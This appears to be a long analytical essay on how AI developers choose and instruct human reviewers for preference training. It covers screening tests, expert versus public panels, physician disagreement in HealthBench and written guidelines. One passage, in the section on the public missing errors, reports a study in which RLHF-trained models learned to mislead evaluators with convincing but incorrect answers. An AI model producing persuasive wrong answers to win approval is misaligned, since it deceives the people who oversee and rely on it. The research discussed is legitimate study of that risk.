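Meta's selection process for *Llama 2* (2023) had four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics and some that involved ranking answers. To pass, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions and score 4 out of 5 on two written examples. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six of 18 requests. Chalkidis associates these tests with people who wrote model answers, and says it is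 unknown whether those who supplied preference ratings also took them. But two of the tests involved ranking, and Meta describes the process as selection for its "different data collection tasks", so the raters may well have taken them too.

Some developers keep selecting for agreement after hiring. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), the researchers sampled at least 10% of every batch of ratings and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. They said they didn't require 100% agreement partly because of cost and partly because doing so could add their own biases to the data.

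### What developers disclose now

Large developers have since become much less open. Chalkidis checked the documents for six model families from five companies, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and found little about how the companies currently select reviewers.

| Developer | Most detailed account of selection | What later documents add, to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT (2022) | Nothing for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 |
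| Anthropic | The 2022 assistant paper | Outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023) | No selection criteria for Llama 3 or Llama 4 |
| Google | Considers gender, age and ethnic diversity in "certain" projects (Gemini 1) | Nothing on screening, for Gemini or Gemma |
| Alibaba | None | None |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's process for collecting preference ratings as "similar to Llama 2", so the process may or may not include the tests. Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the silence: trade secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, nothing new to report, and the growing use of AI feedback.

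His survey doesn't cover models released in 2026, but Anthropic's system card from that year, quoted earlier, still lists preference selection as one of the crowd workers' tasks. The companies that supply those workers are therefore probably still screening them somehow. If the suppliers write the tests, the developer may not know exactly what candidates had to agree with.

Smaller and more open projects publish more about their screening. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, used a task-based test to choose its outside reviewers. All reviewers then went through a calibration phase, and only those who agreed with expert labels often enough could start work. Selection for agreement is still in use, but it isn't universal. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the public dataset HelpSteer2 required its roughly 1,000 reviewers to be fluent in English and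 live in the United States, while MultiPref qualified its 189 reviewers by education. Those rules don't test candidates' opinions, but they still exclude most of the world's population.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 equally careful people apply for a reviewing job. On contested questions, 60 share the researchers' view and 40 do not. The test has 20 yes-or-no items, 14 uncontested and 6 contested. The 60 match the reference answer 90% of the time on every item. The 40 match it 90% of the time on the uncontested items but only 30% of the time on the contested ones.

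The average score is 18 in the first group (20 × 0.9) and 14.4 in the second (14 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3). With a cutoff of 15, about 99% of the first group (59 people) and 48% of the second (19 people) pass. People with the majority view make up 60% of the candidates but about 75% of those hired, even though none of the rejected candidates was careless.

Small changes to the test matter a lot. The last column of this table gives the chance that someone answering at random would pass.

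| Test | Pass from first group (60) | Pass from second group (40) | First group's share of those hired | Random guesser passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20, six items contested | 59 | 19 | 75% | 2% |
| 16 of 20, six items contested | 57 | 10 | 86% | 0.6% |
| 17 of 20, six items contested | 52 | 3 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 15 of 20, two items contested | 59 | 38 | 61% | 2% |
| 11 of 14, no items contested | 57 | 38 | 60% | 3% |

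An employer who raises the cutoff from 15 to 17 as a precaution excludes few additional guessers, since 98% of them already fail, but also excludes most of the remaining dissenters.

The test raises the share of people who hold the researchers' view even when most candidates reject it. If only 40 of the 100 candidates shared that view, nearly all of them would pass, along with about 29 of the other 60. People who shared the researchers' view would then make up about 58% of those who passed.

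The change also affects the reward model. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer answer A in a contested pair, then A is preferred by 66% of the original pool of candidates and 75% of those hired. By the formula given earlier, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers grows from 0.66 to 1.11.

### Do real tests select for values?

The example assumes what a critic of these tests would have to prove. Spelled out, the argument is:

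1. Screening tests contain items on which careful, well-informed people disagree.
2. The reference answers to those items reflect the researchers' own views.
3. Candidates who share those views match the reference answers more often.
4. There are enough of these items, and the cutoff is high enough, to affect who passes.

C: Therefore, the people hired share the researchers' views more often than the candidates did.

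The first premise is probably true of most tests that cover sensitive topics. OpenAI's set included judgmental and political texts. *BeaverTails* (2023), a paper on a safety dataset, reports disagreements during the work over how an AI assistant should handle marijuana legalization and gun control. Still, people can recognise a text as political without sharing its politics. A socialist and a libertarian can both flag the same rant about taxes, but they are more likely to disagree about which of two answers about taxes is better.

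The second premise fits what OpenAI and Meta published. Meta collected answers from several team members, which should reduce the influence of any one person's quirks, but colleagues at an AI company may well have similar outlooks.

I would be less sure of the third premise if candidates know what the employer wants. The studies that link attitudes to ratings asked people for their own opinion, and nobody's job depended on the answer. A conservative who wants the work can guess what an AI company thinks about a joke and answer accordingly. The test then selects people who are good at predicting the employer's view, whatever they believe. Their ratings may still follow that view as long as they keep trying to guess it.

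On the fourth premise, the published accounts don't give the number of contested test items. The effect in the worked example almost disappears with two contested items out of 20, but it is large with six. The argument is plausible, but nobody outside these companies can tell how much the effect matters in practice.

### The case that tests remove careless workers

Developers can fairly reply that many people who take on online work don't read the instructions. Researchers testing *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowd workers debate their answers, found that many workers rushed through the training. The researchers then switched to a quiz that taught the rules and screened people at the same time. In two datasets examined in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025), 15% and 19% of participants had failed the original researchers' quality checks.

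Low agreement can be good evidence of carelessness when questions have correct answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) ranked workers by their agreement with others and, separately, by the quality of their written explanations. The two rankings were similar. The researchers removed the quarter of workers with the lowest agreement and everyone whose explanations were poor.

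Screening is harder to defend for matters of opinion. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common filters for unusual rating behaviour on safety ratings of chatbot replies and on a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their job. In the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. In the safety data, two of the three did slightly better than that, but only when they removed fewer than a tenth of the participants. When they removed more, the filters often excluded honest dissenters and kept careless participants.

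They also found that this happens because the filters rely on careless people answering at random. Most careless participants were indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks "safe" will often agree with the majority if most replies are safe. These filters compare participants with one another, not with a researcher's reference answers, so the finding applies only indirectly to screening tests. But scoring a contested item against a reference answer penalises dissenters in the same way.

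### What the held-out reviewers show

OpenAI's data seem to offer a direct check. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of reviewers from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test, and these reviewers produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened reviewers did. They also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6% for the screened reviewers.

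This result is hard to explain whether the test selected people with similar values or removed careless ones, because either should have made the screened group agree more. One possible explanation is that the suppliers had already removed the worst workers. Another is that the two groups judged different comparisons. In the summarization project, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, so a modest difference in difficulty could produce a five-point gap. The instructions also changed between training and the final evaluation.

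The comparison would in any case have missed a fairly strong selection effect. In the worked example, two randomly chosen members of the original candidate pool would agree on about 74% of the items, and two randomly chosen hires on about 76%. Overall agreement rises by only two points, even though the mix of views on the team changes a lot, because most items are uncontested and the hired group still includes dissenters.

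The shared preference for InstructGPT doesn't settle the question either, because InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3, and people with very different politics can notice that. Ouyang and colleagues say more work is needed on requests where people disagree about the right behaviour.

The reward model test described earlier doesn't help either, because all five of its groups apparently consisted of screened reviewers.

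### A test that separates carelessness from disagreement

A developer could avoid much of the problem by keeping the contested items in the test but not counting them towards the score. In the last row of the table, candidates pass if they answer at least 11 of the 14 uncontested items correctly. Both careful groups pass at the same rate, 96%, so the split between them stays at 60 to 40. A random guesser still fails 97% of the time. Someone who always gives the same answer also fails if the correct answers are evenly divided between yes and no.

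The researchers who decide which items are contested may agree with each other and not notice that others would disagree. It would be safer to use items with a checkable answer, such as a wrong sum, and to show the rest to a varied outside panel first. Repeating a few contested items later in the test would also help distinguish careless candidates, who will often contradict themselves, from those with a settled view, who should give the same answer again. When a candidate's verdict doesn't match the expected one, the developer could show her the relevant facts and ask whether she wants to change it. A mistake that she corrects once she has the facts is close to the definition of a skill error.

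Reviewers who have already rated many items can be assessed statistically instead. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 reviewers, 20% of whom belonged to a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. Standard methods, which treat departures from the consensus as mistakes, misjudged the minority's views more often as the share of divisive items rose. The NUTMEG model allows each group its own correct answer and estimates how often a person departs from their group's answer through carelessness. Its estimates of reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the closest standard method. The simulation was built to fit the model's assumptions, so real data would be harder. An employer would also need to know who belongs to which group, which may run into the legal obstacle that OpenAI described. Ivey and colleagues suggest that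 groups based on rating behaviour could work instead.

To find out what an existing test selects for, a developer would have to hire some people who failed it. It could choose them at random, give them the same items as those who passed, and keep their ratings out of training. If they failed because they were careless, they should also do badly on uncontested items and contradict themselves on repeated ones. If they failed because of their values, they should do about as well as those who passed on uncontested items and differ from them consistently on contested ones. OpenAI's held-out group couldn't show this, because it mixed people who would have passed the test with people who would have failed.

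## Selecting experts or a cross-section of the public

An organisation can choose reviewers for their expertise or because they represent the people the AI will affect. A cardiologist can see that an answer recommends the wrong dose, but someone who has lived with heart failure for ten years may be a better judge of whether it would frighten a patient needlessly. Cardiologists might catch every error and still apply values that few patients share, and even a perfectly representative panel of patients might unanimously prefer a wrong answer.

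### The market for professionals

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic found their reviewers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly paid professionals instead. Chatbots now write well enough about ordinary subjects that most readers find little to correct, and only a specialist would notice many of the remaining mistakes. Even specialists can struggle to find them. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who works for the data company Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour.

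Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, including dermatologists at up to $250 an hour and poets at up to $150. Mercor claims more than five million experts on its home page, but its chief executive put the number of doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network at just over 100,000, according to Dagens PS. The larger figure probably counts everyone who ever signed up.

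Mercor's *Investment Banking Expert*, a standing job listing, illustrates the work. Bankers build a financial model and write the criteria a grader will use to mark an AI's attempt. They also grade AI-written sales documents against what a managing director would send, and explain each deduction. The company tells them, "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against." They apply with a résumé and a short interview conducted by an AI, which together take about 20 minutes.

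Surge AI similarly asks professors from top-ranked institutions to turn their scholarly judgment into training examples. In *Work at the Leading Edge of AI*, it invites professionals to review and design problems that today's models can't solve.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the change abruptly. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people who had been training its chatbot Grok and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. The Decoder adds that this was a third of the annotation team, and that staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts. The email to staff, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, said that the company no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". By March 2026 it was looking for bankers, traders and credit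 analysts (NDTV Profit's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers To Teach Grok Finance*). But in June, Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* reported that xAI had temporarily stopped hiring specialists, at least partly because its human resources department couldn't keep up.

Mercor asks bankers about their experience and how clearly they write, not about their values, but hiring by profession probably selects for values too. Bankers who have spent years on takeovers are likely to share some views about risk and about what a document may leave out. A managing director's standard for a sales document is useful to a bank that wants to sell software to other banks, but the company's employees or pensioners might have a different one.

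### How far experts agree

If professionals knew the right answer, they would usually agree. OpenAI tested this on a large scale with HealthBench (2025), a set of health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. Many of these physicians also judged whether AI answers met the criteria, and OpenAI used their judgments to check its automatic grader.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so a pair agreed a little over three-quarters of the time. But the physicians accepted 77% of what they saw, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Agreement corrected for chance is only about 0.36. OpenAI's own paper reports raw agreement of 55% to 75%, presumably because it counts agreement differently.

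To find out where the disagreement came from, Borgohain and Mariathas split up the variation in the verdicts:

verdict = overall average + physician + criterion + remainder

Differences in physicians' general tendency to accept or reject explained 2.4% of the variation, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, and when the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

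The 2.4% figure doesn't rule out a larger role for physicians' values. If one doctor puts candour first and another puts comfort first, the first will reject some gentle answers that the second accepts and accept some blunt ones that the second rejects. Their overall acceptance rates could still be identical, and their disagreement would then fall entirely in the remainder. The remainder would also include any inconsistency in a physician's own grading, which can't be separated out because no physician graded the same case twice. In an older study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined the same borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

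A separate panel of physicians had labelled some conversations as uncertain because medicine has no settled answer, and others because the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously. Graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases with only medical uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, but on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or unclear. A plausible explanation is that doctors who know a question is open can agree that a good answer should admit it, but when a detail such as the patient's age is missing, they make different assumptions about it. Supplying the missing facts might then resolve many apparent differences of opinion among experts. However, the labels explain only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement has some other cause.

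Many HealthBench criteria also require value judgments. Three AI models classified about 70% of the criteria as "normative" by majority vote, although the individual models' figures ranged from 71% to 91%. Doctors disagreed slightly more on criteria with more evaluative language, but that language accounted for only 1.2% of the variation. Value judgments may divide doctors less than expected because medical schools teach them similar ideas of what is appropriate. If so, their agreement on such criteria reflects the profession's values, which patients may not share.

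*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, nursing notes and sales forecasts. The experts who set the tasks had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other experts from each occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes tell from a model's style. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

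The researchers scored a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as the average of

1 − |H1 − H2|

where H1 and H2 are their scores. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement. The graders reached 70.8%. Two people who chose all three verdicts equally often at random would reach about 56%. The InstructGPT contractors agreed slightly more often than that on much quicker comparisons, so experience and an hour's attention don't seem to guarantee consensus. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

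The graders' reasons help to explain this. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and following instructions. Two competent accountants could disagree about how much it matters that a correct spreadsheet is ugly. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so verdicts may depend more on taste as models improve.

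Newer studies have found just as much variation. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing, though the true value for endorsing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, not about AI output. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the questions, which is an easy standard to meet and one that three people always meet on a yes-or-no question. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34.

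### The case for moral experts

When experts disagree about values, an employer might look for people who know more about values, but philosophers have long argued over whether such people exist.

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued against A. J. Ayer and C. D. Broad, who thought that moral philosophers have no special authority to say what people ought to do. His argument goes roughly like this:

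1. Someone who thinks for herself about a moral question has to gather facts, pick out the relevant ones, combine them with her moral views and guard against bias toward her own interests.
2. People who understand moral concepts and arguments, and have plenty of time, do this better on average than people who don't.
3. Moral philosophers have training in argument, understand moral concepts and can think about them full time.

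C: Therefore, moral philosophers will reach sound conclusions more often than other people.

Singer's claim is about averages, so a thoughtful nurse may still be wiser than a particular philosopher. He attributes philosophers' supposed advantage entirely to reasoning and time, not to better moral instincts.

David Archard took the other side in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He rejected several popular objections to moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree too much and that morality isn't objective. His own argument was different:

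1. Experts have a command of their subject that other people lack, which gives other people a reason to defer to them.
2. Moral philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts by which ordinary people run their lives.
3. Ordinary people already have a command of those precepts.

C: Therefore, moral philosophers have no special command of the morality on which their theories rest.

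One could accept all three premises and still think that philosophers have some expertise that other people lack. Anyone can check the axioms of arithmetic, but most people couldn't prove much with them. Archard concedes that philosophers may have limited expertise in developing a full set of moral judgments, but he says they shouldn't want others to defer to it, because people should make up their own minds (autonomy) and decide public questions together (democracy).

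The value of expertise depends a lot on whether a question calls for a long chain of reasoning or for weighing a few things that everyone understands. A philosopher might spot that a chatbot's advice on allocating scarce kidneys contradicts itself, but she has little advantage over anyone else in choosing between a candid eulogy and a tactful one. Most preference ratings seem more like the choice between eulogies.

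Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested part of Singer's second premise in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave more than 300 professional philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public, pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward a single person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards, which is evidence against the idea that they were applying principles they already held.

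Singer could reply that a quick questionnaire doesn't give anyone "plenty of time". In a second paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. The order of the cases still mattered just as much, even for philosophers who said they were experts on the issue. Neither study tested months of work on a problem, so philosophers may well do better when they write a book. But reviewers judge one item after another, often quickly, so the experiments are quite a good model of their job. An employer would do better to randomise the order of the items than to rely on a philosophy degree.

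### A doctor grades an answer about life support

Suppose a woman's father has been unconscious and on a ventilator for three weeks since a cardiac arrest, and his doctors have asked whether the family wants to continue treatment. She writes to a chatbot, which tells her that he has about a 5% chance of a recovery he would find acceptable, calls further treatment futile and suggests letting him go. An intensive care doctor rates this answer poorly. Whether the doctor's expertise supports that rating depends on her reason for it.

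| Her objection | Kind of judgment | What could change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| His chance of waking is higher than the answer implies | Medical | Data on similar patients |
| It doesn't explain how staff prevent distress when they remove a ventilator | Mostly medical | Evidence on what relatives need to know |
| It gives a figure without asking about scans or the cause of the arrest | Medical | The missing results |
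| It calls the treatment "futile" | Mixed | Data on the odds, but not on which odds are too low |
| It is too blunt | Mixed | Evidence on how relatives react, but not on how much candour is worth |
| It recommends stopping | Mainly a value judgment | Chiefly what the father would have wanted |

A small calculation separates the medical part of the recommendation from the rest. Let p be the chance of a recovery that the father would find acceptable, B how good that recovery would be for him, and C how bad it would be to go through more treatment without it. On a simple weighing of the two, it makes sense to continue if

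p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

The doctor can estimate the chance of recovery much better than the daughter can, but has no similar authority over how bad a failed attempt would be relative to how good a recovery would be. If the father would have considered a failed attempt 1/9 as bad as a recovery is good, the threshold is 10%, and a 5% chance is too low. If he would have considered it 1/49 as bad, the threshold is 2% and they should continue. Two doctors who agree on the 5% can therefore rate the same recommendation in opposite ways.

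Even p is only partly medical, because it depends on which recoveries he would accept. The doctor also knows things that bear on B and C. She may have seen patients adapt to disabilities they once said they could never live with, and that evidence could properly change the daughter's mind. But the doctor has also spent her career with patients who were dying badly, which might have made her too pessimistic or simply realistic, and it's hard to say which.

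Relatives aren't perfect stand-ins either. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed studies in which relatives and other chosen representatives predicted what treatment a patient would want in hypothetical situations. The predictions were right 68% of the time. Since even relatives can misjudge a patient's wishes, a stranger of the same age and background may well misjudge them too.

### How researchers have asked the public

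Several projects have tried to collect judgments from a broad range of people instead of from experts or a small team of contractors.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, which Ali and colleagues also used. The participants were born in 75 countries. The researchers matched the British and American samples to the census, and chose people elsewhere for variety. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI. They then had up to six conversations with models drawn from a set of 21, and scored the answers on a sliding scale. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about values or a controversial subject.

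The researchers found that the ranking of the models depended on whom they asked and what the conversation was about. Older participants were more likely to ask about elections and travel, and younger ones about relationships and job searches. If reviewers write their own requests, as they sometimes do at Outlier, the choice of reviewers therefore affects both which subjects the model gets feedback on and which answers are preferred.

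PRISM covered many countries but few people in most of them. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a percentage to within about three points either way, with 95% confidence. The margin is 14 points if a group has 50 people in the sample and 22 points if it has 20, so a few people can't reliably show what a group thinks. Members of a group also often disagree, as they did in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, so no single woman or conservative can represent the views of all women or conservatives. A large sample can deal with this problem too, because it shows how opinion is divided.

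Recruitment adds a bias that these margins don't include. PRISM participants were online, mostly wrote in English and had chosen to do paid studies. Experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, so researchers who use Prolific to recruit ordinary people may have to check that they aren't recruiting experts.

Researchers at Meta and elsewhere used much larger samples in the Community Alignment project, described in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. For example, the models seldom gave the kind of answer that people with traditional values might have chosen.

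Even a perfect sample of reviewers can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone asks whether to move her mother into a care home, and every answer advises her to put her own career first. A reviewer who believes that children should look after their parents can only pick the answer with the nicest wording. In the formula from Ferrara and colleagues, a reviewer's preference for a feature has no effect if both answers have it or both lack it, because the difference between them on that feature, δ1 − δ2, is then zero. Her choice therefore gives the reward model no information about her main objection.

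Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore prompted a model to write sets of answers that expressed deliberately different values. Models trained on people's choices from these sets learned their differing preferences better. An organisation that shows a diverse panel nearly identical answers wastes much of the money it spends on the panel. The researchers then used their method to collect almost 200,000 comparisons in the five countries.

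### A sample is not a mandate

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for an AI instead of rating its answers. The participants were chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

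Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting patterns. To pick statements that every group could accept, the researchers used a score that multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

score = product over all groups of (1 + votes in favour) / (2 + all votes cast)

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. With two large groups, a statement that 80% of each group supports scores about 0.64. A statement supported by 100% of the first group and 50% of the second scores only about 0.50, although its average support is 75%. This scoring protects a minority better than a simple majority vote, if the minority is distinct enough for Polis to identify it as a group.

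The drawback is that the method favors statements that hardly anyone objects to. Statements that divided the groups, such as one putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, didn't make the final list. Most people can agree that an AI should be honest and kind. The eulogy is difficult because honesty and kindness conflict, and a list of widely accepted principles doesn't settle which should take priority.

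The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and language understanding, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. On a standard test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. Public input evidently didn't make the model worse, though the similar ratings could mean that the public's principles had less effect than one might have hoped.

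Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution it used for Claude 3. The 1,000 participants had no say in whether it did so or in what happened to their other principles. The other 260 million or so American adults had not chosen the participants to represent them and could not vote them out.

OpenAI's collective alignment survey (2025) collected the public's views but left decisions to the company's staff. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests and explain their choices. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drew up possible changes. Its staff adopted some, postponed others, and turned down one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences,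 citing the risk of mass persuasion.

That refusal may well have been wise, since the risk falls on everyone and not only on the user who likes the answer. But it shows that the company had the final say. If a company can overrule the public whenever it judges that it has a good reason, the survey informs the company and may embarrass it, but doesn't bind it. The survey is still useful, because without it the company would have had to guess what people in those 19 countries thought, and would probably have guessed that they thought much like its staff.

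### The public can miss errors

A cross-section of the public also includes many people who can't tell whether an answer is correct. Training on their ratings can make this worse, because it rewards the model for whatever convinces them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After training on feedback, the models gave answers that people with a few minutes per item found more convincing, but the models were no better at the tasks. People accepted incorrect answers 24% more often on a reading test and 18% more often on a programming test. The programming evaluators could code, so some skill in the subject wasn't enough to protect them.

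This objection applies more to some of the public's judgments than to others. A layperson who rates the advice on the ventilator may have no idea whether 5% is right, but she can say whether she would want to hear the figure in the first sentence if it is.

### Dividing the work

A two-stage review can give experts the factual questions and the public the trade-offs. For example, doctors would first correct the errors in several answers about life support, discarding any they can't correct. A broad panel, including people who have been through intensive care or lost a relative there, would then choose among the accurate versions. This prevents the panel from rewarding a confident mistake and lets it, rather than the doctors, decide how gentle the answer should be.

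The first stage should also deal with missing information. The HealthBench results suggest that some disagreements would shrink if the reviewers knew the patient's age or test results. Adding such details to the question might prevent a dispute, so this should be tried before asking 1,000 people to settle it.

Experts and the public could also divide the work of scoring. In HealthBench, physicians chose the criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned. An organisation could instead let physicians decide whether an answer meets each criterion and let the public decide how many points each is worth.

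Suppose answers to the daughter's question are graded on three criteria: giving the correct odds, explaining how staff keep a patient comfortable, and asking what her father would have wanted. Answer A meets the first two and answer B the last two. If doctors give the criteria 8, 5 and 3 points, A scores 81% and B 50%. If the public gives them 4, 5 and 8 points, A scores 53% and B 76%. The higher-scoring answer changes even though both groups agree on what each answer contains. These numbers are invented, and at present a developer usually wouldn't know whether the public cares less about the odds than doctors do, or more.

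Asking reviewers separate questions about qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness would also help. Of the responses that participants in the experiment by Ali and colleagues rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic. A single overall rating would have hidden that conflict and how each person resolved it.

The weights can reflect the public's values only if the criteria are fairly factual, and most of HealthBench's apparently aren't. A doctor who decides whether an answer is "appropriately cautious" has already made the trade-off meant for the public. Someone would have to rewrite the criterion as something she can check, such as whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance.

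Trade-offs also depend on facts, so the public may need to hear from experts before judging them. In a deliberative forum, a representative group reads briefing material, questions specialists and discusses the issue before it votes. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI chatbots in 2023, with more than 1,500 people from four countries. A forum suits hard questions much better than a rating screen does, but it is far too slow for thousands of individual answers, so it is more suitable for setting general weights or rules that reviewers then apply.

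The organisation also has to decide which questions are factual. A hospital might classify "treatment is futile below a 5% chance" as medical and send it to the doctors. The public would then never see the most contested value judgment in the exercise. Including a few patients and relatives among the people who sort the questions would reduce that risk and cost much less than asking a representative sample to rate every answer.

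## What written guidelines can and cannot settle

Even carefully chosen reviewers may give verdicts that the organisation dislikes, so most organisations write guidelines, the rules and examples that reviewers have to follow. A reviewer who follows them may give a verdict she disagrees with, so her ratings can reflect the organisation's values rather than her own.

### Giving an opinion or applying a standard

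Reviewers report their own view under descriptive instructions, and apply the organisation's standard under prescriptive ones, whether or not they agree with it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that neither is better in general. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs their opinions, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs reviewers to apply that policy. Röttger and colleagues think it is a mistake not to choose between the two, because nobody can then tell whether the data records a range of opinions or a single standard. They looked at 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and couldn't clearly assign two of them to either type. For one of these, reviewers had 11 detailed criteria, but some depended on personal opinion, such as whether a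 post used a "problematic" hashtag.

To show the difference, they hired 60 workers in the United Kingdom through Mechanical Turk and randomly divided them into three groups of ten men and ten women. All 60 judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. These were hard cases, because three earlier annotators had split two to one on every post.

| Group | What reviewers had to decide | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
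|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Whether the post was abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guidelines | Whether the post met detailed written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's does, but works for more than two reviewers. The correction matters a lot here because the two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the first group, which reached 73.9%.

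Giving reviewers a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Reviewers apparently interpreted words such as "abusive" according to their own views. Only the full guidelines increased agreement, and part of that increase may have come from another instruction. Röttger and colleagues had also asked that group, but not the other two, to ignore their personal feelings.

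The experiment was small, and high agreement doesn't prove that the third group applied the criteria correctly, since everyone could have misread the same sentence. But the groups were random, so they presumably held a similar range of opinions about hate speech, and kappa was still almost four times as high with full guidelines as with none. High agreement among people who follow detailed rules is therefore very weak evidence that they share values. It mostly shows that the rules are clear and people are following them. An employer who wants to know whether reviewers share a view has to ask for their opinions, preferably before training them.

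Low agreement also means something different under each type of instruction. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement as a fault to repair when reviewers are applying a standard, because either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. When reviewers are giving opinions, disagreement may be what the researcher wants to record.

Anthropic's 2022 instructions to reviewers were largely descriptive, while OpenAI's instructions for its summarization project were prescriptive. This may help explain why OpenAI's reviewers agreed with its researchers more often than Anthropic's reviewers agreed with theirs, though the tasks also differed.

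### Features and violations

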